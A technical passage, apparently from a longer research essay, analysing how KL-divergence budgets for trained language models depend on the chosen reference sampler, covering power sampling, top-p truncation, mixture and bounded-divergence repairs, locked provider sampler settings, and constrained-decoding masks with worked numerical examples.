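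On real tasks, more likely responses are often better. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt at temperature one and kept the one with the highest log-probability. By the best-of-n formula, the divergence of this method from the raw distribution is at most 4.2 bits. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, but results against greedy decoding were mixed. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of candidates grew, either because the model was too weak for its confidence to be a good guide to correctness or because the rule selected short answers that skipped the reasoning. They also fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the better result was a 19% relative gain over greedy decoding, for Phi-3.5-Mini. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best checkpoint during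 training.

Karan and Du made the stronger claim that sharpening can nearly replace reinforcement learning. They approximated the power distribution at T = 0.25 with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The sampler generates a block of 192 tokens, then attempts ten revisions. In each attempt, it picks a random earlier position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its likelihood under the base model. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison on newer models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, with results much less favourable to sharpening. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

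| Study and model | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | not reported | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | not reported | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | not reported | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

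Zhang and colleagues report that power sampling recovers 18% to 27% of the reinforcement learning gain. Their baseline was already sharpened, since it sampled at temperature 0.6 with some truncation. When the gain is also measured from low temperature for Karan and Du's two models, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of it. The choice of baseline therefore explains only part of the difference between the two papers' results, and the rest must come from the models, the training runs or the sampler. In Karan and Du's table, low temperature alone achieved 67% and 54% of the full gain from base model to GRPO. A budget measured from a token-level tempered reference would not count the changes behind that gain.

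Outside mathematics, Karan and Du's sampler had its largest margin over GRPO on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 59.8 percentage points higher. GRPO training on mathematics had lowered that model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the margin is better evidence of damage from training than of what sharpening can do.

On AIME, a harder mathematics contest, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling, although reinforcement learning roughly doubled their main model's score. With power sampling, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. The sampler's settings may partly explain this, since it used ten rewrites per block for responses of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,072 in the original work. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample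 Where You Struggle*, argue that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points, so rewriting from random positions wastes most of the effort. But when Zhang and colleagues restricted rewrites to positions where they expected the base and trained models to differ most, the results didn't improve.

In their most informative experiment, they generated nearly all the text with the base model, but inserted the GRPO model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's (about 4% of positions). This recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Inserting the base model's own top token at such positions, after the same opening word, recovered only about half of the gain. Token-level temperature never changes which token ranks first, so it can't reproduce these swaps. Sequence-level sharpening could in principle, as the X and Y example shows, so the experiment rules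 out only the token-level version of the claim.

In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis and colleagues look for the sampler with the best chance of solving a task, subject to a minimum entropy and a maximum cross-entropy to the base model. The same two quantities appear in the formula for divergence from a tempered reference. The best sampler multiplies the power distribution by a factor that grows with the score from a verifier, such as a set of unit tests. The best policy under a KL budget has the same form when the power distribution is the reference. Divergence from that reference therefore measures the verifier's contribution and excludes the contribution from sharpening.

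If a response's chance of passing rose linearly with its average log-probability, the verifier would add nothing and sharpening alone would be optimal. This can hold only roughly, because a test result is pass or fail while log-probability varies continuously. In experiments on two programming benchmarks, a temperature chosen on this assumption did about as well as one tuned by hand. A decoder that also estimated whether the code would pass came first in 16 of 18 comparisons. On the MBPP benchmark with the smallest model, it solved 54.5% of problems within five attempts, against 38.2% for temperature alone. Each test set had only 64 problems, so the narrower wins are weak evidence that this decoder is better.

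*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) also finds that sharpening helps only when the base model already suits the task, and that it is not guaranteed to improve on low-temperature sampling. All this evidence is consistent with the view that sharpening optimizes the model's own likelihood, and so raises a reward to the extent that likelihood predicts that reward. On school and competition mathematics, likelihood predicts a good deal of the reward, so divergence measured from a tempered reference leaves out a real part of what training achieved.

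Sharpening that the budget doesn't count can also change behaviour that people rely on. Suppose all three Y responses in the earlier example reach the same correct answer. A majority vote over many raw samples picks that answer with 60% of the votes. After sequence-level tempering to 0.5, the X answer wins with 57%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines this problem in systems that combine several samples, where repeated responses can settle on a stable but wrong consensus. A model with this fault has zero divergence from the matching power distribution.

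### Choosing T after seeing the policy

The divergence depends on T, so someone who sets T after training can choose the value that minimizes it. The divergence is smallest when the tempered distribution's outputs and the policy's outputs have the same average surprisal under the raw probabilities. In the running example, the policy's outputs average 1.853 bits and raw samples average 1.648, so the reference has to be flatter than the raw distribution. The minimum divergence is 1.30 bits, at a temperature of about 1.51.

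This is only 0.04 bits better than the raw distribution, but a developer who had promised T = 0.5 would gain 0.44 bits. Under a budget of 1.5 bits, the trained policy fails at T = 0.5 and passes at any T above about 0.66.

Adjusting T reduces the divergence more for other policies. The policy that produces D half the time has an average surprisal of 2.91 bits, more than a uniform choice among the four tokens, so its divergence keeps falling as T rises, from 1.20 bits towards 0.28. If a model has collapsed onto the base model's most likely answer, its divergence instead falls to zero as T does. Collapse is the more realistic case for reasoning models. Karan and Du found that GRPO's responses cluster where the base model's likelihood is highest, so choosing a low T after training would probably make the divergence look small.

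A developer may also have good reasons to revise T. Papagiannis and colleagues show that, under one plausible rule for how much diversity to require, the best temperature rises with the number of attempts per problem. Some samplers have no single temperature, such as the one Chang and colleagues analyse, which lowers the temperature at each step according to how much a source document changes the model's prediction.

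If the reference may vary in the same way, each position can have its own T, chosen to give the lowest divergence. Suppose the policy writes a two-token response, always answering A at the first position and producing D half the time at the second, and the raw probabilities at both positions are those of the running example. The best single T gives a divergence of 2.04 bits. With a T near zero at the first position and a very high T at the second, the divergence drops to 0.28 bits.

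## Measuring against a truncated sampler

A company that serves its model with top-p, top-k or min-p may choose that truncated sampler as its reference. Truncation then uses none of the budget, however many tokens the sampler removes, because the truncated base model is itself the reference. A policy that stays inside the sampler's support never diverges more from the truncated sampler than from the raw distribution. The two divergences differ by the average of −log₂ Z, summed over positions, where Z is the probability mass the sampler keeps at each position.

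The divergence is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a token that the sampler removes, so the policy's 1% on D makes its divergence from top-p 0.9 infinite. If training had also removed D and split its 1% between B and C in proportion to their probabilities, B and C would rise to 0.909 and 0.091, and the divergence would be 1.31 bits, which is within a budget of 1.5. The same change would increase the policy's divergence from the raw distribution from 1.34 to 1.39 bits.

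Any language model sampled without truncation has infinite divergence from a reference that removes tokens, even when the model is the base model and the reference is its own truncated version. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) notes the same problem for attention weights, which also come from a softmax.

A policy can therefore meet this kind of budget only if its developer truncates it too, and only if it keeps no tokens that the reference drops. Using the same truncation rule for both models doesn't guarantee that. For example, top-p 0.9 applied to the policy that produces D half the time keeps D, A and B.

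Researchers who evaluate text generators ran into this problem earlier. They measure KL from human text to the model's text, with human text in the place of the policy. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) notes that top-k and top-p usually improve a model's text but would probably give the model an infinitely bad score, and calls this "perhaps too harsh a penalty".

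An auditor who estimates the divergence from samples can also get a finite estimate when the true value is infinite. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 responses from the trained policy is D, and the estimate would then be about 1.30 bits. If D had a probability of one in a million, there would be a 99% chance that none of 10,000 responses was D. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position avoids this error, but only at positions that the sampled responses reach.

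### How an early token changes what may follow

Li and colleagues describe a truncated sampler as a pruned tree. Each node is the text so far, and its branches are the tokens that survive truncation there. Suppose responses are two tokens long, and the base model chooses the second token from E, F and G.

| First token | Probabilities of E, F and G | Second tokens that top-p 0.9 keeps |
|---|---|---|
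| A | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | E |
| C | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | E, F, G |

A policy may write F after C, but its divergence is infinite if it ever writes F after A. The reference excludes "A, F", which the raw distribution produces 2.5% of the time, but allows "C, G", which the raw distribution produces only 2.25% of the time. Truncation removes responses that contain at least one unlikely step, and these aren't always the least likely responses overall.

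*Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a related result for models that fill in several tokens at once. A model choosing between "New York" and "Los Angeles" might draw each word separately, with the right probabilities, and write "New Angeles". If the original distribution gives such a combination zero probability, the KL for that block of text is infinite, and so is the KL for the whole response, provided the model has any chance of reaching that context.

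The kept set can also change abruptly when the base model changes slightly. At top-p 0.8, A and B together exactly reach the threshold, so the sampler removes C. If an update lowered B's raw probability from 0.300 to 0.299, C would return, and the divergence of the policy without D would fall from infinity to about 1.3 bits.

Another rule, ε-sampling, keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold ε. If no token passes, Li and colleagues' version always picks the most probable one. If ε is 0.05 and the base model gives thirty tokens equal probability, none passes, so the reference allows only one of them.

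### Keeping the divergence finite

The table shows what the usual repairs do to three policies, all measured against top-p 0.9.

| Measure | Base model, raw sampling | Trained policy | D half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL without repair | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| KL after truncating the policy to the reference's kept set | 0 bits | 1.31 bits | 0 bits |
| KL from a reference with 1% of the raw distribution mixed in | 0.26 bits | 1.33 bits | 4.48 bits |
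| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.03 bits | 0.38 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Truncating the policy to the reference's kept set K means replacing its probabilities at each position with

P′(v) = P(v) / P(K) if v is in K, and 0 otherwise

where P(K) is the policy's total probability on K. The result is accurate if the company also serves the policy this way, which requires running the base model alongside it to find K for every token. If the company truncates the policy only for the calculation, the result can be badly misleading. The policy that produces D half the time otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, so removing D turns it into the reference exactly, and its measured divergence is zero. Developers who use this repair should therefore also report how much probability it removed, which is 1% for the trained policy and 50% for this one.

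Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, apply a similar mask during training. Their method, NLPO, lets the policy sample only from the top-p set of a periodically refreshed copy of itself. They suspected that the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, was a core cause of unstable training. Because the mask follows the policy, each refresh can admit tokens that the base model's top-p would remove. NLPO therefore doesn't keep the policy inside a truncated base model's support. Their KL penalty compares the policy with the untruncated initial model, so it stays finite.

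### Mixing in the raw distribution

The mixture repair changes the reference instead of the policy:

R_e(y) = (1 − e) · R(y) + e · p(y)

Here R is the truncated sampler, p is the raw distribution, and y is a whole response. This describes a sampler that switches truncation off for an entire response with probability e. Since R_e(y) is at least e · p(y) for every response,

KL(P‖R_e) ≤ KL(P‖p) + log₂(1/e)

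With e at 1%, any policy's divergence from the mixture is at most 6.64 bits more than its divergence from the raw distribution, whatever the length of the response. Truncation still uses almost none of the divergence budget, because the truncated base model diverges from the mixture by at most 0.0145 bits per response.

This repair restores some of the probability that training gave to the truncated words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* explains that the training loss on each observed word is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that can't identify exactly which words are impossible therefore has to give some probability to all of them. Truncation removes that probability from the words it cuts, and e sets how much of it the reference gets back.

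If the base model writes 1,000 tokens with raw sampling, and the truncated sampler would keep 0.99 of the probability at every step, the base model's divergence is about 6.6 bits from a mixture applied once per response and about 52 bits from one applied at every token. With the response-level mixture, the first token that the truncated sampler would have removed rules out the truncated component, so later removed tokens add only what they would against the raw distribution. The token-level mixture adds an extra 6.64 bits for each removed token, but its guarantee is weak because the extra could reach 6,644 bits over 1,000 tokens.

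The mixture loses most of the protection that an infinite divergence provided. The base model with raw sampling stays within a 10-bit budget when measured against the response-level mixture, although nearly all its 1,000-token responses contain a token that truncation removes. Lowering e to one in a million doesn't help much, because a policy could still include removed tokens in about 55% of its responses and stay within 10 bits.

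An older repair, from *Sparse Text Generation* (2020), was designed to compute perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, when some probabilities are zero. It adds a small constant ε to every token's probability and then renormalizes. But all removed tokens then have the same probability, so a slightly unusual word is no more likely than gibberish if both were removed. Mixing in the raw distribution preserves the base model's ranking of those tokens. The constants also add up over a large vocabulary. With 151,000 tokens and ε at one in a million, they make up 13% of the total probability at every position.

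*Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (2023) argues that this smoothed perplexity still doesn't faithfully reflect the truncated distribution. The paper proposes a decoder that reweights the model's outputs to match human text on chosen metrics, and proves that the support of the resulting distribution includes that of human text. A company that served its model through such a decoder could use that distribution as the reference without ruling out anything that people write.

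### Bounded divergences

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite even if the policy and the reference have no outputs in common:

TV(P, R) = ½ Σ |P(y) − R(y)|

JS(P, R) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(R‖M), where M = ½(P + R)

Total variation is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions, so it can't exceed 1. *Sparse Text Generation* interprets Jensen-Shannon divergence with a coin toss. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two distributions, draws an output from it, and shows only the output. The divergence is the average information that the output gives about the result of the toss, so it can't exceed 1 bit.

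Both measures rank the policy that produces D half the time as closer to the reference than the trained policy is. They measure how much probability moved and give little or no extra weight to where it went. A total variation budget of 0.01 would let a policy put 1% of its probability on any output, including a harmful one that the reference never produces.

Bounded divergences such as total variation stop distinguishing between policies once responses are long. The total variation between a raw sampler and its truncated version is the probability that a raw response contains at least one removed token. If truncation keeps 0.99 of the probability mass at each step, that probability is 0.63 for 100 tokens and 0.99996 for 1,000. Since total variation can't exceed 1, a policy that writes only gibberish gets almost the same score at 1,000 tokens as the untrained base model. Adding up per-token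 values would separate them again, but the chain rule doesn't hold for these divergences, so the sum would not be the divergence between whole responses.

Truncated data can distort Jensen-Shannon divergence too. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) uses this divergence to track how a model's next-token distribution changes from one step to the next, using logs of the 50 most probable tokens. The paper warns that renormalizing these lists can exaggerate spikes in the divergence when consecutive lists have few tokens in common. An auditor who compares two models using only their top tokens would have the same problem.

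Reporting two numbers works better than any of these repairs: the share of responses that fall outside the reference's support, and the KL divergence of the remaining responses. These are 1% and 1.31 bits for the trained policy, and 50% and 0 bits for the policy that favours D. A developer could then set a strict limit on the share and an ordinary budget for the divergence.

### Truncated samples with untruncated likelihoods

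Some training methods both sample from the reference and compute probabilities under it. If the samples come from a top-p sampler and the probabilities from the raw distribution, the method uses two different references. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the resulting error.

Their method starts from the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β in place of λ. The formula's normalizer, Z_ref (not the kept mass Z), is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference's responses. They estimate Z_ref from samples, using 24 per prompt in their main experiments, and then train the policy to match the formula's log-probabilities.

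If the samples come from a truncated sampler, the estimate converges to that sampler's normalizer, Z_ν. The error in its logarithm combines a sampling error, which shrinks as the developer draws more samples, and a truncation error, log Z_ν − log Z_ref, which stays the same. Sampling error tends to make the estimate too low, while truncation can push it in either direction. The two errors can partly cancel, so drawing more samples can make the average error larger.

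Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.2, Cheng and colleagues' default. If raw samples are correct 30% of the time and truncated samples 40% of the time, the normalizers are 45.2 and 60.0, and the lasting error is 0.28 nats. The target probabilities then add to 75% instead of 100%, so no policy can match them.

The error also affects the divergence budget. The best policy's KL divergence from its reference is its average reward divided by β, minus log Z_ref, so overestimating log Z_ref by 0.28 nats makes the reported divergence 0.41 bits too low.

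Cheng and colleagues bound the lasting error using the total variation between the two samplers' complete responses. They stress that top-p 0.95 does not mean a total variation of 0.05, because small differences accumulate over the tokens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.2, the bound is 2.1 nats at a total variation of 0.05 and reaches its maximum of 5 nats at a total variation of 1. The bound is therefore close to useless as an estimate for long responses. They avoid the problem by drawing reference samples at temperature 1 with top-p at 1.

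### Who sets the sampler

The deployed sampler is a fixed reference only if its settings stay fixed, and for commercial models the provider often controls them. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), Anthropic changed the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models on 22 May 2025, to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. Anthropic explained how to undo the change, but customers who had never set top-p began receiving outputs from a different distribution without changing their own software.

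Switching to the new default can add up to 14.5 bits of divergence per 1,000 tokens, measured from the old default, even if the model is unchanged. The old default's divergence from the new one is infinite if it ever produces a token that the new one excludes. A customer who followed Anthropic's instructions and restored the old value of 0.999 would therefore exceed any budget set against the new default.

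In February 2025, Anthropic changed the default temperature for new prompts in its Console, the web interface for developers, from 0 to 1. The change matched the default in its API, the interface that customers' software uses. Until then, developers who kept both defaults tested their prompts in the Console with near-greedy decoding, then deployed them through the API with much more varied sampling.

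Providers have since taken many of these settings away from customers:

- On Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Willison, in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, also lists the removal of these parameters.
- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting.
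- For Gemini 3, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.
- Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests with these parameters but ignore them, as Schmalbach, a software developer, reports from Google's migration guide. EvoLink, an AI vendor, quotes Google as planning to return an error in later generations.

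An ignored parameter is worse for a divergence budget than an error, because nobody learns that the sampler has changed. Whether a parameter is rejected or ignored can depend on how the request reaches the model. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that it ignores the parameters that Anthropic itself would reject. A company that specified top-p 0.9 as its reference could send that value with every request, receive normal responses, and still be using the provider's default. If the default keeps more tokens, some of those responses may have zero probability under the company's stated reference.

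Locked settings have the advantage that all customers use the same sampler, at least until the provider changes it. But outsiders can't check the divergence. GPT-6 Astra's API doesn't expose log-probabilities, so they can't compute the KL divergence or the kept mass.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that text from three Claude models carries a watermark from 3 November 2026, but that on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a request with non-default temperature, top-p or top-k might produce text without it. If this watermark works by changing how the sampler chooses tokens, as some do, it is part of the deployed sampler, and a reference described only by temperature and top-p would be incomplete.

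The developer of an open-weight model can recommend sampler settings, but whoever runs the model chooses them, so a budget set against the recommended settings may not apply to the outputs users see.

### Narrowing the kept set

A developer who controls the sampler can lower a policy's measured divergence without changing the policy. An example is a policy that always answers B, under a budget of 1.5 bits.

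| Top-p of the reference | Kept tokens | Kept mass | Divergence of always answering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1.74 bits |
| 0.9 | A, B, C | 0.95 | 1.66 bits |
| 0.75 | A, B | 0.80 | 1.42 bits |
| 0.4 | A | 0.50 | infinite |

The policy fails at the first two settings and passes at 0.75. Top-p alone can't reduce the divergence further, because it never removes A while keeping B. But vLLM applies banned words and logit bias before truncation. If the developer also bans A, then B's share of the remaining probability rises to 0.60, and a top-p of 0.55 removes every answer except B. The reference then always answers B, as the policy does, so the divergence is zero.

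Top-p 0.5 sampling keeps at least half the probability at every step. If the policy uses only kept tokens, measuring against this sampler instead of the full distribution can lower the divergence by up to 1 bit per token, or 1,000 bits over a 1,000-token response.

An auditor can reverse the effect by asking for the average of −log₂ Z on the policy's own text, where Z is the total raw probability of the tokens that survive both bans and truncation. At top-p 0.75 this average is 0.32 bits, and adding it to the 1.42 bits measured from the truncated distribution recovers the 1.74 bits measured from the raw distribution.

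Greedy decoding is the narrowest truncation because it keeps only the most likely token at each step. If the base model and the trained model both use greedy decoding, the divergence for a prompt is zero if their responses match and infinite if they don't.

Training could raise A's probability from 0.50 to 0.99 without changing the measured divergence. Moving 0.11 of the probability from A to B would make the divergence infinite, because B would then rank first. A harmful answer could also rise to a close second while the measured divergence stayed at zero, and customers would start to see it if someone turned random sampling back on.

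Most real training would make the KL infinite. If the top token changed independently at 4% of positions, the rate Zhang and colleagues found, a 100-token greedy response would match the base model's less than 2% of the time. Total variation is more useful here because it is 0 or 1 for each prompt, so its average over prompts is the share of prompts on which the response changed.

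## Measuring against the base model conditioned on output constraints

Some applications can only use responses that meet a fixed requirement. A database can't run a query that doesn't parse, and software that reads JSON, a common data format, fails on a missing bracket. A developer who trains a model for such an application may not want meeting the requirement to use up any of the divergence budget. The constrained reference makes that part free, because it is the raw distribution conditioned on meeting the requirement:

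R(y) = p(y)/q if y meets the constraint, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the raw distribution, and q is the probability that a raw response meets the constraint.

### Splitting the divergence in two

Suppose a policy always meets the constraint. For every response it can produce, the raw probability is q times the constrained reference's probability, so the log-ratio against the raw distribution is larger by log₂(1/q). This difference is the same for every response, so it carries over to the average:

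KL(policy‖raw) = KL(policy‖constrained) + log₂(1/q)

The trained policy in the running example never answers A, so it meets the constraint "not A", for which q is 0.50. Of its 1.34 bits of divergence from the raw distribution, 1 bit comes from avoiding A and 0.34 bits come from how it divides probability among B, C and D.

The identity is also useful for comparing samplers. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure each sampler's divergence from the raw distribution, although they want to know its divergence from the constrained reference. The two divergences differ by log₂(1/q), which is the same for every sampler that meets the constraint, so the differences between samplers are the same under both references.

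If the policy gives any probability to an output that violates the constraint, its divergence from the constrained reference is infinite. This will usually happen when a developer relies on training alone. Kim, Thonet and colleagues point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) that a fine-tuned model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so fine-tuning can't completely eliminate any response.

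A version of the split still works for a policy that rarely violates the constraint. Suppose the trained policy answered A 1% of the time and kept the same proportions among B, C and D. Its divergence from the raw distribution would be 1.25 bits, with 0.92 from A's fall from 50% to 1% and 0.33 from the shift among B, C and D. An auditor can report both figures alongside the violation rate.

### The least divergent way to obey a rule

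KL divergence is never negative, so by the identity a policy that always meets the constraint must diverge from the raw distribution by at least log₂(1/q). Only the constrained reference achieves this minimum. Every other policy that satisfies "not A" diverges by more than 1 bit. For example, a policy that always answers B diverges by 1.74 bits.

This is a special case of a theorem by the information theorist Csiszár. *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration* (2026) states it for any set of distributions that is convex (mixing two members gives another member) and closed in total variation. If at least one member has finite divergence from a starting distribution, exactly one member is closest to that distribution, and it is called the I-projection. The theorem only guarantees that the total divergence is at least the sum of the two parts, but they are equal when the set is defined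 by a rule about which outputs a policy may produce.

Kim and colleagues call the constrained reference the "gold" model for this reason. A model that always wrote the same valid response would also satisfy the constraint but would lose nearly all the base model's other behaviour.

Anyone taking the formula from a paper should check the logarithm. The proof in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) correctly identifies the closest distribution, but its last lines add q where they should add log(1/q). That mistake would make a rarer constraint appear to require less divergence from the base model.

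### Local masking gives a different distribution

Serving engines normally mask each token that would make a valid response impossible, renormalize, and continue, instead of sampling from the constrained reference. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, believe that the common open-source tools and the OpenAI API all enforce structured output this way.

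Suppose responses are two tokens long and start with a or b. The base model writes a valid second token only 1% of the time after a, but any second token is valid after b.

| First token | Raw probability | Chance that the raw continuation is valid | Constrained reference | Local masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.01 | 8% | 90% |
| b | 0.10 | 1 | 92% | 10% |

A raw response is valid with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109. Responses starting with `a` contribute 0.009 of that, or about 8%. Masking doesn't change the probabilities at the first step, because both tokens can still lead to a valid response. After `a`, masking forces a continuation that the model would have chosen 1% of the time.

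The masked sampler diverges from the constrained reference by 2.78 bits. It diverges from the raw distribution by 5.98 bits, while the constrained reference diverges from the raw distribution by 3.20 bits. A mask is a form of truncation in which a rule chooses the kept tokens, so the 5.98 bits are again the average of −log₂ of the kept mass. This is 6.64 bits after a, which occurs 90% of the time, and 0 bits after b.

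Confusing the two distributions can therefore use up a whole budget. If a developer promises to measure from "the base model conditioned on valid output" but computes the probabilities with a masked sampler, a policy identical to the true constrained reference will seem to have diverged by 2.65 bits. This equals the bound for best-of-16, even though the outputs were selected only for validity.

To sample correctly one token at a time, an engine would have to multiply each token's raw probability by the chance that a raw continuation after that token will meet the constraint. Park and colleagues call this chance the expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero. The true value is a sum over all possible continuations, and a real model has too many of them to compute it.

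Kim and colleagues prove that no general shortcut exists, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find). They construct a base model that writes a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, with a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. A token-by-token model that matched the constrained reference would give positive probability only to solvable puzzles. Anyone could then use it to tell quickly whether a puzzle has a solution, which the conjecture rules out.

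Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because any response that started with 0 had to end up as 00000.

Masking may not guarantee a valid response. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening JSON brackets until it reaches its token limit. The mask allows each token, but the finished text is invalid. A masked sampler that can produce such text has infinite divergence from the constrained reference, which gives invalid text zero probability. They fix this by also masking any token that would leave the model too little space to finish a valid response.

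### How large the distortion is, and how to correct it

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the distortion for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for small logical formulas. The KL between the constrained reference and the masked sampler ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. If those figures are in nats, the largest is about 0.75 bits.

They computed the divergence with the constrained reference where a budget puts the policy. They also compared the distributions only on the valid responses among 1,000 raw samples. A response that masking produces often but raw sampling almost never does, such as 00000 in Park and colleagues' example, would be missing from that set, so the published figures may understate the distortion.

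Their correction is a small model that estimates the missing factor, the chance that a finished response will parse. Its inputs are the candidate token and the records that the masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. They trained it on 1,000 unconstrained responses per grammar. The table averages their results over the 14 grammars. ASAp, Park and colleagues' method, lowers its estimates of the missing factor as it discovers dead ends.

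| Method | Average KL | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| Learned correction, logistic regression | 0.04 | 2.52 |
| Learned correction, small neural network | 0.03 | 3.64 |

ASAp eventually converges to the constrained reference, but 100 samples are far too few for it to do so. Park and colleagues found that on some benchmarks its divergence from the reference had barely improved after 2,000 samples. The learned correction is fast but approximate, and on one of four database-query tasks, plain masking was closer to the constrained reference than the learned correction was.

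Other methods use more computation at sampling time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use the Markov chain method that Karan and Du applied to the power distribution, but regenerate text under the mask so that every version is valid. The unknown q cancels out of the rule for accepting a new version. After ten steps, KL was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking, depending on how they chose the part to regenerate. The best variant rewrote the whole response at each step.

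*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works on many partial responses at once. According to Dang and colleagues, it extends each partial response by a token sampled under the mask, weights the response by how much the mask distorted that step, and then resamples, which copies heavily weighted responses and drops others. In the two-token example, responses starting with a would receive a weight of 0.01 and those starting with b a weight of 1. With thousands of partial responses, the share starting with a would settle near the correct 8%. With only ten, there is a 35% chance that none starts with b, and resampling can't add one.

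Later work improves how this method proposes tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) draws tokens and rejects invalid ones instead of masking the entire vocabulary, then corrects the weights for those rejections. Dang and colleagues add a simpler statistical model of the base model's text that can estimate the probability of a valid ending. They report convergence with significantly fewer partial responses.

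Rejection sampling, which draws raw responses until one is valid, is the only exact method among these. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya et al., 2025) makes it faster while keeping it exact. After each attempt, the sampler records every invalid branch it passed, including the ones it didn't take, and removes their probability from future draws. On an XML task, it needed 440 attempts to collect 100 valid responses, while plain rejection sampling hadn't collected that many after 2,000.

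Sampling from the right distribution can also improve results. On 1,034 database questions, Parys and colleagues' sampler produced queries with the correct result 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking. They also report a KL 3.2 times lower than masking's. That ratio is hard to interpret because they estimate KL from 100 samples, and this estimate is above zero even for an exact sampler.

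### Estimating the constraint's share

An auditor can calculate a policy's divergence from the constrained reference by measuring its divergence from the raw distribution and subtracting log₂(1/q). Finding q is difficult. The obvious estimate is the acceptance rate, the share of raw responses that meet the constraint.

On Parys and colleagues' database questions, plain rejection sampling needed an average of 2.06 attempts per valid query. The average of log₂(1/q) is therefore about 1 bit or less, so choosing the constrained reference would make little difference. The choice matters much more when the base model rarely meets the constraint. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a model for test files for SQLite, a database engine, only 2 of 500 raw responses satisfied their grammar, an acceptance rate of 0.4%, which gives about 8 bits.

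With two successes, however, a 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the constraint could account for anywhere from 6 to 11 bits. That range is wider than the total divergence of best-of-16. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a bit takes about 200 valid responses, or 50,000 raw ones at this acceptance rate. Each further bit of constraint doubles the number of raw responses needed. If none of 2,000 raw responses is valid, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the constraint accounts for at least 9.4 bits, but can't set an upper limit.

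Parys and colleagues' pruning helps when an early token shows that a response will fail. It helps little in their example of a constraint that requires a particular token at position 20. A response can then fail only after 19 free tokens, so each failure rules out a tiny share of the possibilities. Pruning also can't help much if the base model gives valid responses almost no probability.

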